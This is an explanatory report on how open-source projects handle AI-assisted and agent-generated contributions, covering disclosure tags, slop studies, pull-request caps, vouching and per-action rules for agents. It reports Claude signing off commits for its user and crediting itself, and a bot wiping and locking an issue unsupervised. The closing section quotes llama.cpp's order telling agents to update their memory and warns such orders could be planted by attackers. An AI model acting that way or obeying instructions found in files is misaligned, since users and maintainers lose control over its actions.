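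Jonathan Corbet, who handles changes to the kernel's documentation, answered that the detail was originally meant to help developers find potentially affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model turned out to have tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. He couldn't say whether it would ever prove useful for either purpose. He thought the kernel project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

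Jakub Kicinski was already removing the tags automatically from the networking patches he handled. His main objection was that inexperienced developers who trust a model's output most need to label their patches but tend not to, out of shame or because they want full credit. A reviewer who relied on the tag would therefore give extra scrutiny to the more careful contributors.

The next day Layton proposed deleting the rule. He argued that people didn't follow it consistently, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained why the kernel was collecting the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman asked him to keep it, saying that the tag already helped with many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintained and that he wanted to get more people to follow the rule. He cared only about knowing which patches to evaluate differently from those a person had made alone, not about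 statistics or the tag's contents.

Others agreed that reviewers needed the information but did not think it belonged in a permanent record. Laurent Pinchart used it to decide how and how soon to review a patch, and a readable note with the submission was enough for him. Brauner suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own requirements. Christoph Hellwig noted that developers who change code with a script often put the script in the commit message, which is more useful than a tag with the tool's name.

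Lorenzo Stoakes had faced an unpleasant reaction after he challenged what he considered a blatant case of undisclosed AI use. He found that the disclosure tag made the subject easier to raise, and thought some information was better than none. Krzysztof Kozlowski replied that slop would never carry the tag, and that seeing it on a reasonable patch made him suspicious for no good reason.

By 22 July the shorter tag had the most support. Corbet reposted Brauner's patch and asked whether the change would persuade maintainers to stop stripping tags. Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily list what it was used for, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, but he didn't ask to make this part of the rule. Layton pointed out that the kernel's patch checker flagged the new format.

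The kernel adopted the shorter version. Copies of the Linux kernel documentation from August and September ask for `Assisted-by: LLM`, followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools. This ended the advertising, but it also defeated both purposes Corbet had described, because nobody can use the tag to find a particular model's work. The tag can now only alert reviewers and provide a rough count of LLM-assisted contributions.

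The compromise lasted about two months. In October, Sasha Levin, who had written the original document, proposed removing the tag, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. Linuxiac reported on 16 October that several prominent maintainers supported the patch but that it had not yet been merged. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, expected the removal to go ahead.

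Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that this information should go in the cover letter, the e-mail that introduces a set of patches. This is close to what Pinchart had asked for in July.

LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell whether generated code caused a defect, and that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable because nobody will know which parts people wrote. The first objection has some force, although most generated code already lacked the `Assisted-by` tag if the maintainers' guesses about AI use are right. The second is exaggerated, because the tag never showed which lines came from a model, and removing it doesn't affect the copyright in code that people wrote.

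### How many contributors comply

In July Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. In Linux 7.3, about 10% of 18,533 commits had it. The increase could mean that more people complied or that more people used AI. Neither figure is a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the untagged commits involved AI. Both may undercount the contributors who disclosed AI use, since Kicinski's script removed tags that contributors had added as the rule required.

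Raskin and colleagues studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop and found that 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start. Another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Both percentages are shares of all the flagged pull requests, including those where no maintainer asked, so the 1.6% doesn't show how often asking works.

The 13.9% doesn't measure the general disclosure rate either, because maintainers chose the sample by flagging work they disliked. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 AI-assisted pull requests and disclose the AI use in half of them. If the people who disclose are also more careful, maintainers might flag only 20 of the 500 disclosed pull requests but 124 of the other 500. The disclosure rate among flagged pull requests would then be 20 out of 144, or 13.9%, instead of 50%. The bias can also inflate the rate, since a label makes it easier for a maintainer to call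 poor work AI slop. Contributors who didn't disclose also broke no disclosure rule if their project didn't have one.

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) avoids this problem by counting disclosures across all of a project's pull requests. It covers 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects. In 2026, the median quantum project had a disclosure on 0.43% of its pull requests, compared with 4.56% for the median project in the other group. All eight of the other projects ask about AI in their pull request template, but only three of the quantum projects do. Asking may therefore increase disclosure, but the difference may also arise because contributors to those eight projects use AI more.

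Calculating a compliance rate from the 4.56% figure requires knowing how many of the pull requests involved AI. If a fifth did, contributors disclosed it in about 23% of those pull requests. If half did, the rate was about 9%. The study therefore treats its figures as a lower bound on AI use. One person can also distort a count. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

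A better estimate would require evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on the label. Researchers could take a random sample of pull requests, survey the contributors anonymously about how they wrote them, and compare the answers with what they had disclosed. Anonymity would give contributors less reason to lie, though some still would.

### The incentive to hide

Disclosing AI use can keep a contributor's patch from being merged. Vlastimil Babka, quoted by Pinchart, argued that if maintainers can't prove undisclosed AI use, a disclosure rule penalises only honest people, "so obviously they won't" disclose. Pinchart replied that kernel development relies on trust, so maintainers will demand more from contributors who have deceived them, or reject their patches outright.

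Both can be right about different contributors. Suppose maintainers merge 60% of changes they believe were written by hand, but only 40% of those labeled as AI-assisted. Someone who wants only one merge then has a better chance if they hide AI use, unless maintainers catch and reject more than a third of unlabeled AI changes. A regular contributor who hides it also risks having future patches rejected, so a much smaller chance of being caught may be enough to persuade her to disclose. This fits Kicinski's observation that the label is missing where reviewers need it most.

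The incentive to hide AI use is strongest where a project bans generated code. Disclosing it rules out a merge, so a contributor with no reputation to protect gains nothing by being honest. De Icaza told the Godot project that AI had helped with his fix, and the project rejected it. Someone who submitted the same patch without mentioning AI might have succeeded. Projects that ban generated code therefore learn little by asking contributors about it, except from those who don't know the rule or won't lie.

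The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, try to reverse the incentive. In their policy, they promise not to penalize contributors for using AI, but say they will reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to disclose AI use as long as reviewers keep the promise. A reviewer who feels the prejudice Kozlowski described may break it unintentionally.

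### What the tools write by default

For many contributors, the default setting of their coding agent determines whether they disclose its use. Some agents add a `Co-authored-by` line to every commit unless the user turns it off. Others add nothing, so the user has to remember the project's rule and write the label herself. Disclosure records can therefore differ between equally honest contributors who use different agents.

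Researchers such as Khosravani and Mockus rely on these signatures to find most of an agent's work. If a toolmaker changed its default signature setting, measured AI use could rise or fall sharply even if people worked the same way.

A default line is also a poor disclosure. It names a product, which Brauner objected to as advertising, but doesn't show whether the agent wrote the whole patch or renamed a variable. It can also break a project's rules. Zarzycki found that, among repositories whose agent instruction files contain rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI in those messages and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, more require disclosure (nearly 6%) than prohibit it (1.9%). A commit without an AI label may therefore come from a contributor who used AI and followed the project's rules.

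The same files can replace a tool's default with the label a project wants. The kernel's documentation tells AI assistants to add the `Assisted-by` line themselves. The developers of shap, a library that explains machine learning models' predictions, instructed Claude to classify its own part in each contribution. Its part should be labeled "autonomous" if it wrote the solution independently, "assisted" if it followed the user's direction, and "advised" if the user wrote the code with its guidance.

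A shared disclosure format saves contributors from learning a different one for every project, but anyone who wants to hide an agent's involvement can still delete the disclosure line before submitting.

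## Can the rules be enforced without shutting out newcomers?

If a contributor deletes the line disclosing AI use, nothing in her patch proves how she wrote it. Maintainers who enforce an AI policy therefore have to rely on indirect signs, many of which, such as a new account or a clumsy description, also fit an honest newcomer.

### Why nobody can prove who wrote a patch

Signatures and bot accounts identify only some of the work done by agents. A squash merge, which combines a pull request's commits into one, can erase the signatures, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Branch names that start with an agent's usual prefix are another sign, but they more often cause human work to be mistaken for AI work.

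Detectors try to recognise generated code from the code itself. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested one on human code from repositories that predate widespread AI assistance. False alarm rates varied by programming language, and the worst was about ten times the overall rate. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of handwritten patches overall but 10% in one language, a project in that language that received 200 handwritten patches a year would make about 20 false accusations instead of two. The detector also gave many more false alarms when it highlighted particular lines or blocks than when it judged a whole file. This is a serious weakness for checking bug fixes, which often change only a few lines.

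An account's behaviour can be better evidence. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a database query engine. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes an account that opened 12 pull requests there in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500. Lamb doesn't have to prove that a model wrote the code, because nobody could have given that many changes much attention. DataFusion's maintainers now use a script to identify such "prolific authors", and it doesn't flag a first-time contributor with one patch. The maintainers close a prolific author's pull requests if that person ignores review comments or pastes in an agent's replies.

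### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained words such as "slop" or "AI spam". They found 1,959 and discarded 173, some because the word meant something else. The remaining 1,786 came from 76 repositories.

The earliest of these pull requests dates from July 2024. The monthly count rose from 50 in October 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026 and was almost as high in June and July, when the data end. Two projects account for about 42% of the sample: Transformers, Hugging Face's library of AI models, with 454, and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, with 291. The median affected repository had fewer than five. Most of the 1,074 people who opened these pull requests opened only one, though one person opened 52.

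Only 11 of the pull requests were merged, while 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without a merge, half of them within about six and a half hours. Two thirds linked to an existing issue. The median one had a single commit and changed two files, the same as in a study of 166,884 pull requests that predated AI coding tools and were mostly merged. A maintainer therefore can't identify slop by its size or by whether it links to a real issue.

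The count of 76 repositories is a minimum, because the search missed projects that close such work without using those words. Some of the growth may come from the word "slop" becoming more popular.

### The reasons they gave

Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to find out why maintainers or bots had flagged or closed each pull request. One pull request could have several reasons. These were the most common, along with build failures:

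| Reason | Maintainers | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | – |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 54 |
| Pointless change | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | – |
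| Build failure | 42 | – |

Of the 1,779 pull requests that were still available when the researchers read them, 439, or about a quarter, were flagged or closed without a stated reason. The paper's table therefore doesn't support the claim in its text that most were. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439, and the share in the other projects is about 10%.

The full table must also leave out some pull requests, because its entries add up to only 1,760 even though a pull request can appear more than once. If all the missing ones had no stated reason, the true share without one would be above a quarter. For that share to exceed half, the 1,321 stated reasons would have to belong to fewer than 890 pull requests, which is possible but not shown in the table.

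An honest first-time contributor can address some of these reasons by fixing a build failure or adding a test, but she can't disprove "looks AI to me" or make her account older. Those last two reasons, appearance and profile, together make up 17% of the reasons maintainers stated. At Transformers, a bot flags new accounts and accounts that have copied unusually many repositories in a day.

### False accusations and bans

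The study can't show how many of these judgements were wrong, because nobody knows which contributors had used AI. About 4% of these contributors protested. Some denied using AI, while others questioned the decision or insulted the maintainers. Raskin and colleagues consider the low number partial reassurance that maintainers weren't mistaking beginners' work for AI's. That reassurance is weak, because a newcomer whose first patch is closed within hours may leave without protesting.

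Researchers could measure the false accusation rate with a blind test. They would mix patches that newcomers wrote before AI coding tools existed with patches that agents wrote for similar issues, remove names and dates, and ask maintainers which ones were AI-generated. The rate would be the share of newcomers' patches that maintainers called AI-generated.

Some projects make it easy to correct the mistake when a person's work is flagged as automated. A bot at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, tells contributors whose work looks generated to add a screenshot or video if they are human and tested it. Electron's bot invites people to resubmit if it closed their work in error. Hora and colleagues describe how the maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label apparently automated submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds. An honest contributor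 loses a few minutes if she sees the message in time.

A ban is harder to undo. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures, 39 of which involved banning or blocking users. The maintainers of OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, warn that they may ban people for low-effort or incorrect work that they determine to be AI-generated. The llama.cpp project added an explicit warning about account bans in March 2026, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. Because authorship is hard to establish, maintainers can defend a ban for repeatedly sending bad work more easily than one for using AI. They can show the contributor what was wrong with the work and let them respond.

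### GitHub's limits on outsiders

GitHub's newer controls avoid the question of authorship by restricting who may send changes and how many. GitHub announced in June 2026 that maintainers could cap how many pull requests each person without write access could have open in a repository. Someone who reaches the cap must close one, or wait for a maintainer to merge or close one, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* has described how to apply one cap across all of an organisation's repositories.

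The user with the accent fix has one pull request, so a cap of three wouldn't affect her. llama.cpp's limit of one for new contributors would affect her only if she had a second fix ready. She couldn't submit it until the first was merged or closed, so if that took two months, the second fix would wait two months too. Somebody who sends slop gets slots back much faster, because maintainers close it quickly. If they took six hours to close each pull request, an account with a cap of three could still send 12 bad ones a day.

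A cap can also slow down experienced developers who are new to a project. If a project had a cap of three, someone like de Icaza, with 60 to 80 improvements to offer, would have to submit them a few at a time or persuade a maintainer to exempt him. On 28 October GitHub added automatic exemptions for people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged in the repository, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). The exemption for merged pull requests rewards regular contributors, but the one for account age could let de Icaza through.

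GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that the cap makes people choose which of their changes deserve a review. The post quotes Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, who says the cap has made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a package manager, says it lets the project keep accepting outside work at a level its maintainers can handle. GitHub chose these testimonials to promote its own feature, and the post gives no figures on the cap's effect.

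DataFusion's experience is less encouraging. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. It capped each person at three during the autumn, but on 1 December Lamb wrote that the total was still climbing. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and a per-person cap doesn't limit how many people contribute. The queue might have grown even faster without the cap, but Lamb has no similar project to compare with DataFusion.

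Another change at DataFusion had a clearer effect. Its automated tests ran on capacity shared across the Apache Software Foundation, and on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests for outside pull requests to the contributors' own copies of the repository, where the tests use the contributors' GitHub allowance. The wait fell to minutes, and the maintainers didn't have to decide which newcomers to trust.

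The collaborators-only setting is much harsher. Since February, maintainers have been able to let everyone read and comment on pull requests but allow only people with write access to open them. GitHub (2026) also introduced a way to switch pull requests off altogether. Under the collaborators-only setting, the user who wrote the accent fix couldn't open a pull request for it. If the maintainers liked her work and wanted to let her submit it herself, they would have to give her write access, which would let her change the project's code directly and is far more than she needs. With the cap, they could add her to the exemption list without giving her that access.

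In June GitHub (2026) extended the collaborators-only option to issues. Chiang considers this change more serious because people who don't write code report problems mainly through issues. In a project that uses both settings, the user couldn't even report her crash in the tracker.

### Vouching and denouncing at Ghostty

The terminal program Ghostty has a middle way between a cap and a closed door. Its maintainers close pull requests from strangers automatically, but a stranger can ask to be let in. Under a copy of Ghostty's contribution guide from May 2026, the user with the accent fix would:

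1. open a discussion in the "Vouch Request" category and explain what she wants to change and why;
2. keep it short and write it herself, without AI;
3. wait for a maintainer to reply `!vouch`;
4. submit her pull request.

People who had contributed before the system began in February 2026 were not vouched for automatically and had to ask like everyone else.

In *Vouch*, Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, proposes that trusted people explicitly vouch for others, now that the effort of contributing no longer filters out most unqualified contributors. His software keeps a plain text file with one user name on each line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow the name. Each project decides who can vouch for others and what happens to people it denounces.

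To make a request, a newcomer has to write a few sentences and wait an unknown time for an answer. Writing without AI is harder for people who struggle with English, though a short request is easier than a full pull request description. Maintainers can read a paragraph far faster than a patch. But a model can also write a convincing paragraph, and nobody can reliably detect it. The request is most useful for letting maintainers decline a contribution early, for example because Ghostty doesn't want the feature.

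The denouncement list is for people Ghostty's maintainers never want to deal with again. Bots close everything a denounced person opens, and other projects can use the public list to block the same people. Ghostty's documents give different conditions for denouncement. The contribution guide reserves it for people who repeatedly break the rules or send low-quality work, while *AI POLICY* threatens to denounce anyone who produces bad contributions that are "clearly AI", without mentioning repetition. The policy also promises to help junior developers who don't use AI, and apologises that others have "ruined this" for them. Ghostty's maintainers are exempt from the policy, on the grounds that they have already shown good judgement.

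Sharing a list makes correct decisions more useful, but it also increases the harm from mistakes. If five projects import Ghostty's list, a person wrongly denounced there is locked out of all six, though only one maintainer looked at her work. Her user name also stays on a public list that an employer could find. Raskin and colleagues worried that their own dataset could have a similar effect, and avoided naming more contributors' pull requests than they needed as examples.

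Projects can also use Hashimoto's software to block only people who have been denounced. Honest newcomers then don't need a vouch, but a denounced person can return with a new account. Requiring a vouch for every new account closes that gap, but honest newcomers then have to get one too.

Vouching is still experimental, and neither Ghostty's guide nor the software's documentation reports how many people have asked for a vouch, been refused or given up. Hora and colleagues found only three policies that include denouncement. There isn't yet enough evidence to say whether the system saves maintainers more time than it takes, or how many good contributors it discourages.

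### Attacks from trusted accounts

Chiang mainly objects that filters based on the sender reduce the number of submissions but do little for security. They stop strangers, but some of the worst attacks on open source software have spread through malicious releases from trusted developers' accounts. He cites the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm. The xz attacker spent a long time contributing to the compression tools before hiding malicious code in them, as Fiona Krakenbürger of the Sovereign Tech Fund explains in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024).

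Someone that patient could pass every test described here. After a few merged patches, the attacker would qualify for an exemption from GitHub's cap, and a maintainer would willingly vouch for them. If other projects shared the list, they would trust the attacker too. An account's age is no more reliable. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes a contributor whose GitHub account had shown almost no activity from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier.

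Chiang accepts that limits can hold back low-quality contributions, but he worries that projects will mistake them for a security measure when the real problem is a lack of reviewers and of careful control over permissions. He cites Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages and announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down, partly because it could no longer operate safely with open membership. Jazzband doesn't support his argument very well, because its members shared permission to change code directly, which made admitting a stranger a security risk. Elsewhere, a stranger's pull request can't change anything until a maintainer merges it.

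Maintainers who use the limits mostly defend them as a way to save time, and they answer the complaint about newcomers by saying that an unlimited queue shuts people out too. Lamb used to believe that anyone who made the effort to learn DataFusion and prepare a change deserved a review. Once there were more pull requests than the maintainers could read, he couldn't guarantee anyone a review. The Godot Foundation also says it needs to reduce the load on reviewers to keep mentoring newcomers. According to *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, organisers of unitaryHACK, an event for newcomers to quantum software, report that unverified AI contributions take up time that maintainers would otherwise spend on mentoring.

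The reply is convincing for a moderate cap, which barely affects someone with one patch and may get it read sooner. It is less convincing for a rule that closes a newcomer's pull request because of who sent it. The time saved benefits newcomers only if maintainers spend it on them. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says he used to put new contributors first, because the project needed more people to write code and teaching them was an investment. He now gives priority to people who use the software, whether or not they are new. He also thinks newcomers have less to gain from maintainers' feedback than they used to, since AI tools can teach them faster. That may be true of programming in general, but a project still needs some newcomers to become maintainers, and AI tools don't provide that.

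### Are projects losing newcomers?

Newcomers were already having less success before GitHub introduced its caps. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 popular GitHub repositories from July 2021 to June 2025. It examines 1,117 pull requests in which people tried to fix a "good first issue" as their first contribution to a project. Maintainers merged 61.9% of these in the year to June 2023, 48.5% in the following year and 42.2% in the year to June 2025.

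Newcomers stayed interested, attempting about 27% of the labelled issues throughout the four years. But the share of issues that maintainers labelled fell from 0.91% before January 2024 to 0.63% afterwards. Godot's maintainers labelled none for 17 months, during which they also changed their contribution guidelines to reduce spam. Hoshikawa and colleagues suspect that AI-generated contributions made the labels less attractive to maintainers, but they call the evidence anecdotal. They didn't measure AI use, so the lower merge rate could come from worse patches, less patient reviewers or both.

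Comparing newcomers' merge rates only before and after a project adopted a cap might make the cap look responsible for a decline that had started years earlier. A better study would compare projects that adopted a cap or vouching with similar projects that hadn't yet done so, and check that newcomers had fared similarly in both groups beforehand.

It would also need to count how many newcomers get a first change merged and then return with another, not just how many appear. At DataFusion, the number of first-time authors rose sharply while Lamb was complaining about slop, so a count of new names could make a struggling project look healthy. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), which tracked early contributors to software for building teams of AI agents, found that the steepest loss came in the first 30 days and that retention changed little after 90. Three months would therefore be long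 enough to see most of the people who return, though finding out who becomes a maintainer would take years.

The strongest evidence would come from an experiment. Projects could require a vouch for a random half of the accounts new to them, give the other half a cap of three, and review contributions from both groups in the same way. If 10% of newcomers normally return with a second merged change, researchers would need about 1,350 newcomers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Few projects have that many genuine newcomers in a year, so several would have to take part.

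People who give up before submitting anything would be the hardest to count. Researchers would need records of unanswered vouch requests and automatically closed pull requests, and could survey the people who made them to find out whether they had moved to another project or stopped contributing. Some of this evidence is already disappearing because GitHub now lets administrators archive pull requests. According to the newsletter Main Branch, archiving closes a pull request and hides it from everyone else, who get a "not found" error if they follow the link. Researchers would therefore need the administrators' help to learn whom a project had turned away.

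## Which actions projects leave to unsupervised agents

A ban on autonomous agents can leave it unclear what an agent may still do. In May 2026, willcl-ark (2026) proposed in *doc: add an AI contribution policy* that nobody should use autonomous agents to contribute to Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. One developer hoped to break that rule by having an agent reproduce a bug, write a test for it and file a pull request on a private server. willcl-ark did not object, and only wanted to stop agents from choosing a task, doing it and submitting the result with no person involved. In the policy wording that Hora and colleagues recorded in August, pull requests "should not be opened or driven by autonomous agents".

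Other projects also base their limits on whether an agent's work reaches other people. llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md* lets agents search the project's issues and pull requests but not create them or comment on them. Rust's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the programming language's main repository, lets contributors use a model however they like if nobody else sees the output. The Apache Software Foundation offers its projects a sample instruction file that directs agents to write to a branch or a drafts folder and let a person do the sending.

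### The rules action by action

The table also draws on policies from rust-analyzer (which analyses Rust code for text editors), JabRef (a reference manager), Ash (an application framework) and attrs (a Python library). Its entry on labels comes from *Remove good first issues label and template* (achow101, 2026), which explains GitHub's permissions. Hora and colleagues' categories are broader than these nine actions, so most of the rules below come from individual policies rather than from a count.

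| Action | Usual rule for unsupervised agents | Example | Who bears the cost of an error | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing code privately | Allowed | Rust: "you are the only one who sees the output" | The operator | Yes |
| Working in one's own copy | Allowed | llama.cpp: "Private forks are exempt" | The operator | Yes |
| Labelling issues | Only for the project's own bots | achow101: "a permission that is granted to only members" | Maintainers and people who search by label | Yes |
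| Opening an issue | A person must describe the problem | rust-analyzer: "describe the problem in your own words" | Whoever tries to reproduce the problem | Maintainers can close it, but the time is gone |
| Opening a pull request | A person must decide to submit it | Bitcoin Core, in Hora and colleagues: not "opened or driven by autonomous agents" | Reviewers | Maintainers can close it, but the time is gone |
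| Replying in review | A person must answer | JabRef: agents must not "Write replies to PR review comments" | The reviewer | Maintainers can hide the reply, but the time is gone |
| Reporting a vulnerability | A person must verify and write the report | Ash: no "machine-to-team pipeline" | The security team, and users if a real flaw becomes public too early | Not once a real flaw is public |
| Merging | A maintainer decides | Rust: LLM reviews "must be advisory-only" | The project and its users | In the code, but not in copies people have installed |
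| Signing off | Only a person can certify the right to submit | attrs: "you take full technical and legal responsibility" | The signer and the project | The project can remove the code, but the record stays |

The maintainers of the code editor Zed write, "we don't accept contributions from autonomous agents". Vitest instead labels suspected cases "maybe automated" and gives a person three days to take over the contribution.

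Agents sometimes sign off commits themselves instead of leaving that to a person. Neil received three pull requests in which Claude had signed off the commits on its user's behalf and added itself as co-author. In July, sedited (2026) proposed that Bitcoin Core discourage such co-author lines, arguing that a co-author should be able to understand the whole commit.

### Why conversation is often more restricted than code

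About two thirds of the policies that mention communication forbid using AI for it (27.8% of Hora and colleagues' whole sample forbid it and 13.9% permit it), while only 15% of those that mention code forbid using AI for code. The communication rules usually apply to people who have a model write their comments as well as to unsupervised agents.

A good patch can be useful no matter who wrote it, but a reply in review is useful mainly for what it tells the reviewer about the author. The attrs maintainers refuse LLM-generated review comments because "we can prompt LLMs ourselves". *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Rust, 2026) explains that the project treats a pull request as a sign that somebody wants to join and learn, but with an autonomous agent "there is no longer someone on the other end at all". The maintainers of pytest, a Python testing tool, also worry that reviewers will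 ask a question and get "an automated loop replaying prompts".

The web-platform-tests project, a shared set of tests for web browsers, has stricter disclosure rules for generated prose than for generated code. Its *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* allows contributors to use a model to help write code, and encourages but does not require them to mention it. If they include generated text in an issue, a description or a reply, they must label it and set it apart from their own words.

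Rules on conversation can be hard on people who write in a second language. The rust-analyzer maintainers accept help with English, but recommend posting the original text alongside any translation. Bitcoin Core's draft had similar advice until a reviewer argued that nobody minds a non-native speaker's grammatical mistakes. Rust's policy warns that "Style is not evidence", since second-language speakers and neurodivergent people are among the most likely to face false accusations.

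SQLite, a widely used database, has the opposite priorities. Its instruction file, quoted in *sqlite AGENTS.md* (Willison, 2026), rules out "agentic code" but allows agents' bug reports if they include a reproducible test case. In May 2026 SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, opened a separate forum for reports from agents and other automated tools (*Forum split*, Hipp, 2026). SQLite says the aim is to spare ordinary users an "avalanche" of generated reports.

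This suggests that projects object less to machine-written text itself than to text nobody can check easily. A developer can check a test case by running it, but can't do that with a paragraph arguing for a change. SQLite also loses little by refusing agents' code, because it rarely takes outside code from anyone.

### Easy issues reserved for people

Some projects bar agents from tasks that agents would probably do best. At rust-analyzer, contributors may not use AI to write code for issues that are marked as easy and come with instructions, though they may use it to understand the codebase. The maintainers could usually fix these issues faster than they can explain them, but they write the instructions to teach contributors. If a fix would take 20 minutes and the instructions take an hour, the maintainers have spent an extra 40 minutes on teaching. That time is wasted if an agent writes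 the fix, even if its code is perfect.

In May 2026, Bitcoin Core's developers deleted the "good first issue" label, which marked easy issues. They had removed it from many issues in February, and achow101 noticed that those issues stopped attracting slop, though this might have been a coincidence. One developer argued that agents would take such issues immediately, perhaps to make throwaway accounts eligible for free cryptocurrency, and that their wordy patches took more effort to review than people's had.

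An opponent of deleting the label replied that newcomers would now have to ask someone what to work on. He proposed charging first-time contributors a tiny amount of bitcoin, which would add up for spammers. The label had also fallen out of use well before 2026, so agents were only part of the reason for deleting it. Under maflcko (2026)'s revision of the contribution guide, newcomers start by reviewing and testing other people's changes, which the project needs more than new code. That may teach them more, but beginners have to judge code before they have written any for the project.

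### The older precedent of dependency bots

Bots were opening pull requests unattended long before coding agents existed. Dependabot and Renovate check the libraries a project depends on and open a pull request when one has a new version. Maintainers accept this because they turned the bot on and know what it will send. The change is usually little more than a new version number, and the project's tests can show whether it breaks anything. The task is narrow but carries some risk, because a new version can contain malicious code.

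*AI usage* (2026) bans fully autonomous contributions unless the project's maintainers have approved them beforehand, and names Dependabot as a permitted bot. The owner of an approved bot counts as the contributor. Rust similarly requires a maintainer to approve each review bot once. The bot also needs its own clearly marked account, and anyone must be able to block it.

JabRef forbids contributors' agents to "Automate the submission of code changes", but it uses its own automation to copy merged fixes between two versions of the program. The automation opens a pull request for each fix, and the pull request merges automatically once the tests pass. If the fix conflicts with other code, the automation opens a draft pull request with the conflicts marked for a person to resolve.

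Bitcoin Core lets its bot, DrahtBot, do even more without supervision. The bot uses a language model to detect spam. It classified an April 2026 issue as spam, then wiped, closed and locked it without waiting for a maintainer. An outsider's agent would not have permission to do this.

Companies' security scanners are also a precedent for uninvited automation. GitHub says maintainers asked the scanners' operators, "Are you really trying to help me, or just help yourself?"

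### Whether an agent's skill matters

The example of the dependency bots suggests that maintainers care more about who asked for the work and who has to check it than about how capable the agent is. Neil's response to the three pull requests supports this. He found the changes "harmless and correct" but closed them without comment because he felt they had nothing to do with his project's needs.

*Speedrunning Open Source* describes a similar case, in which an operator sent 22 generated pull requests in one session with no quality checks. One maintainer closed three of them, in three related projects, within 21 seconds, which is too little time to judge the code properly.

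Linebender, a group of Rust graphics projects, accepts that agents "can produce high-quality code" and doesn't ban them. Its maintainers complain that generated work looks as if someone put a lot of effort into it, so they feel obliged to give more feedback than the contributor has earned.

Under Rust's experiment with generated code, a reviewer must agree to look at a generated change before the contributor opens the pull request. If generated changes make up more than half of those merged in a six-week period, the project stops merging them for at least ten days, regardless of their quality.

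But an agent's skill still affects what it may do once a project has invited it. Rust's experiment bars most contributors from submitting generated changes to the parts of the compiler where a subtle mistake could undermine the language's safety guarantees, because models are good at producing plausible code and such mistakes are hard to test for. Vercel's agents work at the maintainers' request and still can't merge their own changes. JabRef's copying software can merge its own changes, but a person has already accepted the fix it copies. As agents improve, the projects that run them may therefore give them more freedom, while other projects may be no more willing to accept them.

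Projects that welcome uninvited agents are a harder test for the consent explanation, which can never be proved wrong if every permission counts as consent given in advance. The work agents create for maintainers gives a clearer prediction, since we would expect projects trying to limit that work to make the operator do much of the checking.

AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, fits that prediction. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, its maintainer Nicholas Tindle welcomes agents' pull requests as "somebody else paying for your compute". Contributors' agents have to fill in a template, write enough tests and try out the change. A person also has to sign the contributor agreement in a browser, which agents are still bad at, and the project closes the pull request if nobody signs within a week. AutoGPT now gets very few pull requests that don't work, but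 maintainers still have to spend time turning down working ones that don't fit the project's plans.

Plate, a text-editor toolkit, tells agents to answer review bots themselves. This breaks the usual rule on replies, but an exchange between bots takes up little of a reviewer's time.

### Instructions addressed to agents

A few projects now write rules addressed to agents. The best-known example is in llama.cpp's contribution guide and instruction file. The maintainers bar agents working without human oversight from contributing, and order them to "STOP, and UPDATE your memory or configuration" so that they no longer target the project. The maintainers of DSPy, a framework for building software with language models, tell agents to have their users submit the work instead.

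The order to update memory could keep an agent away permanently, but only if the agent has a memory that lasts between sessions. An operator may also have good reason to block the order, because an agent that changes its own settings whenever it reads such an order in a stranger's file would be unsafe. An attacker could put a similar order in a repository.

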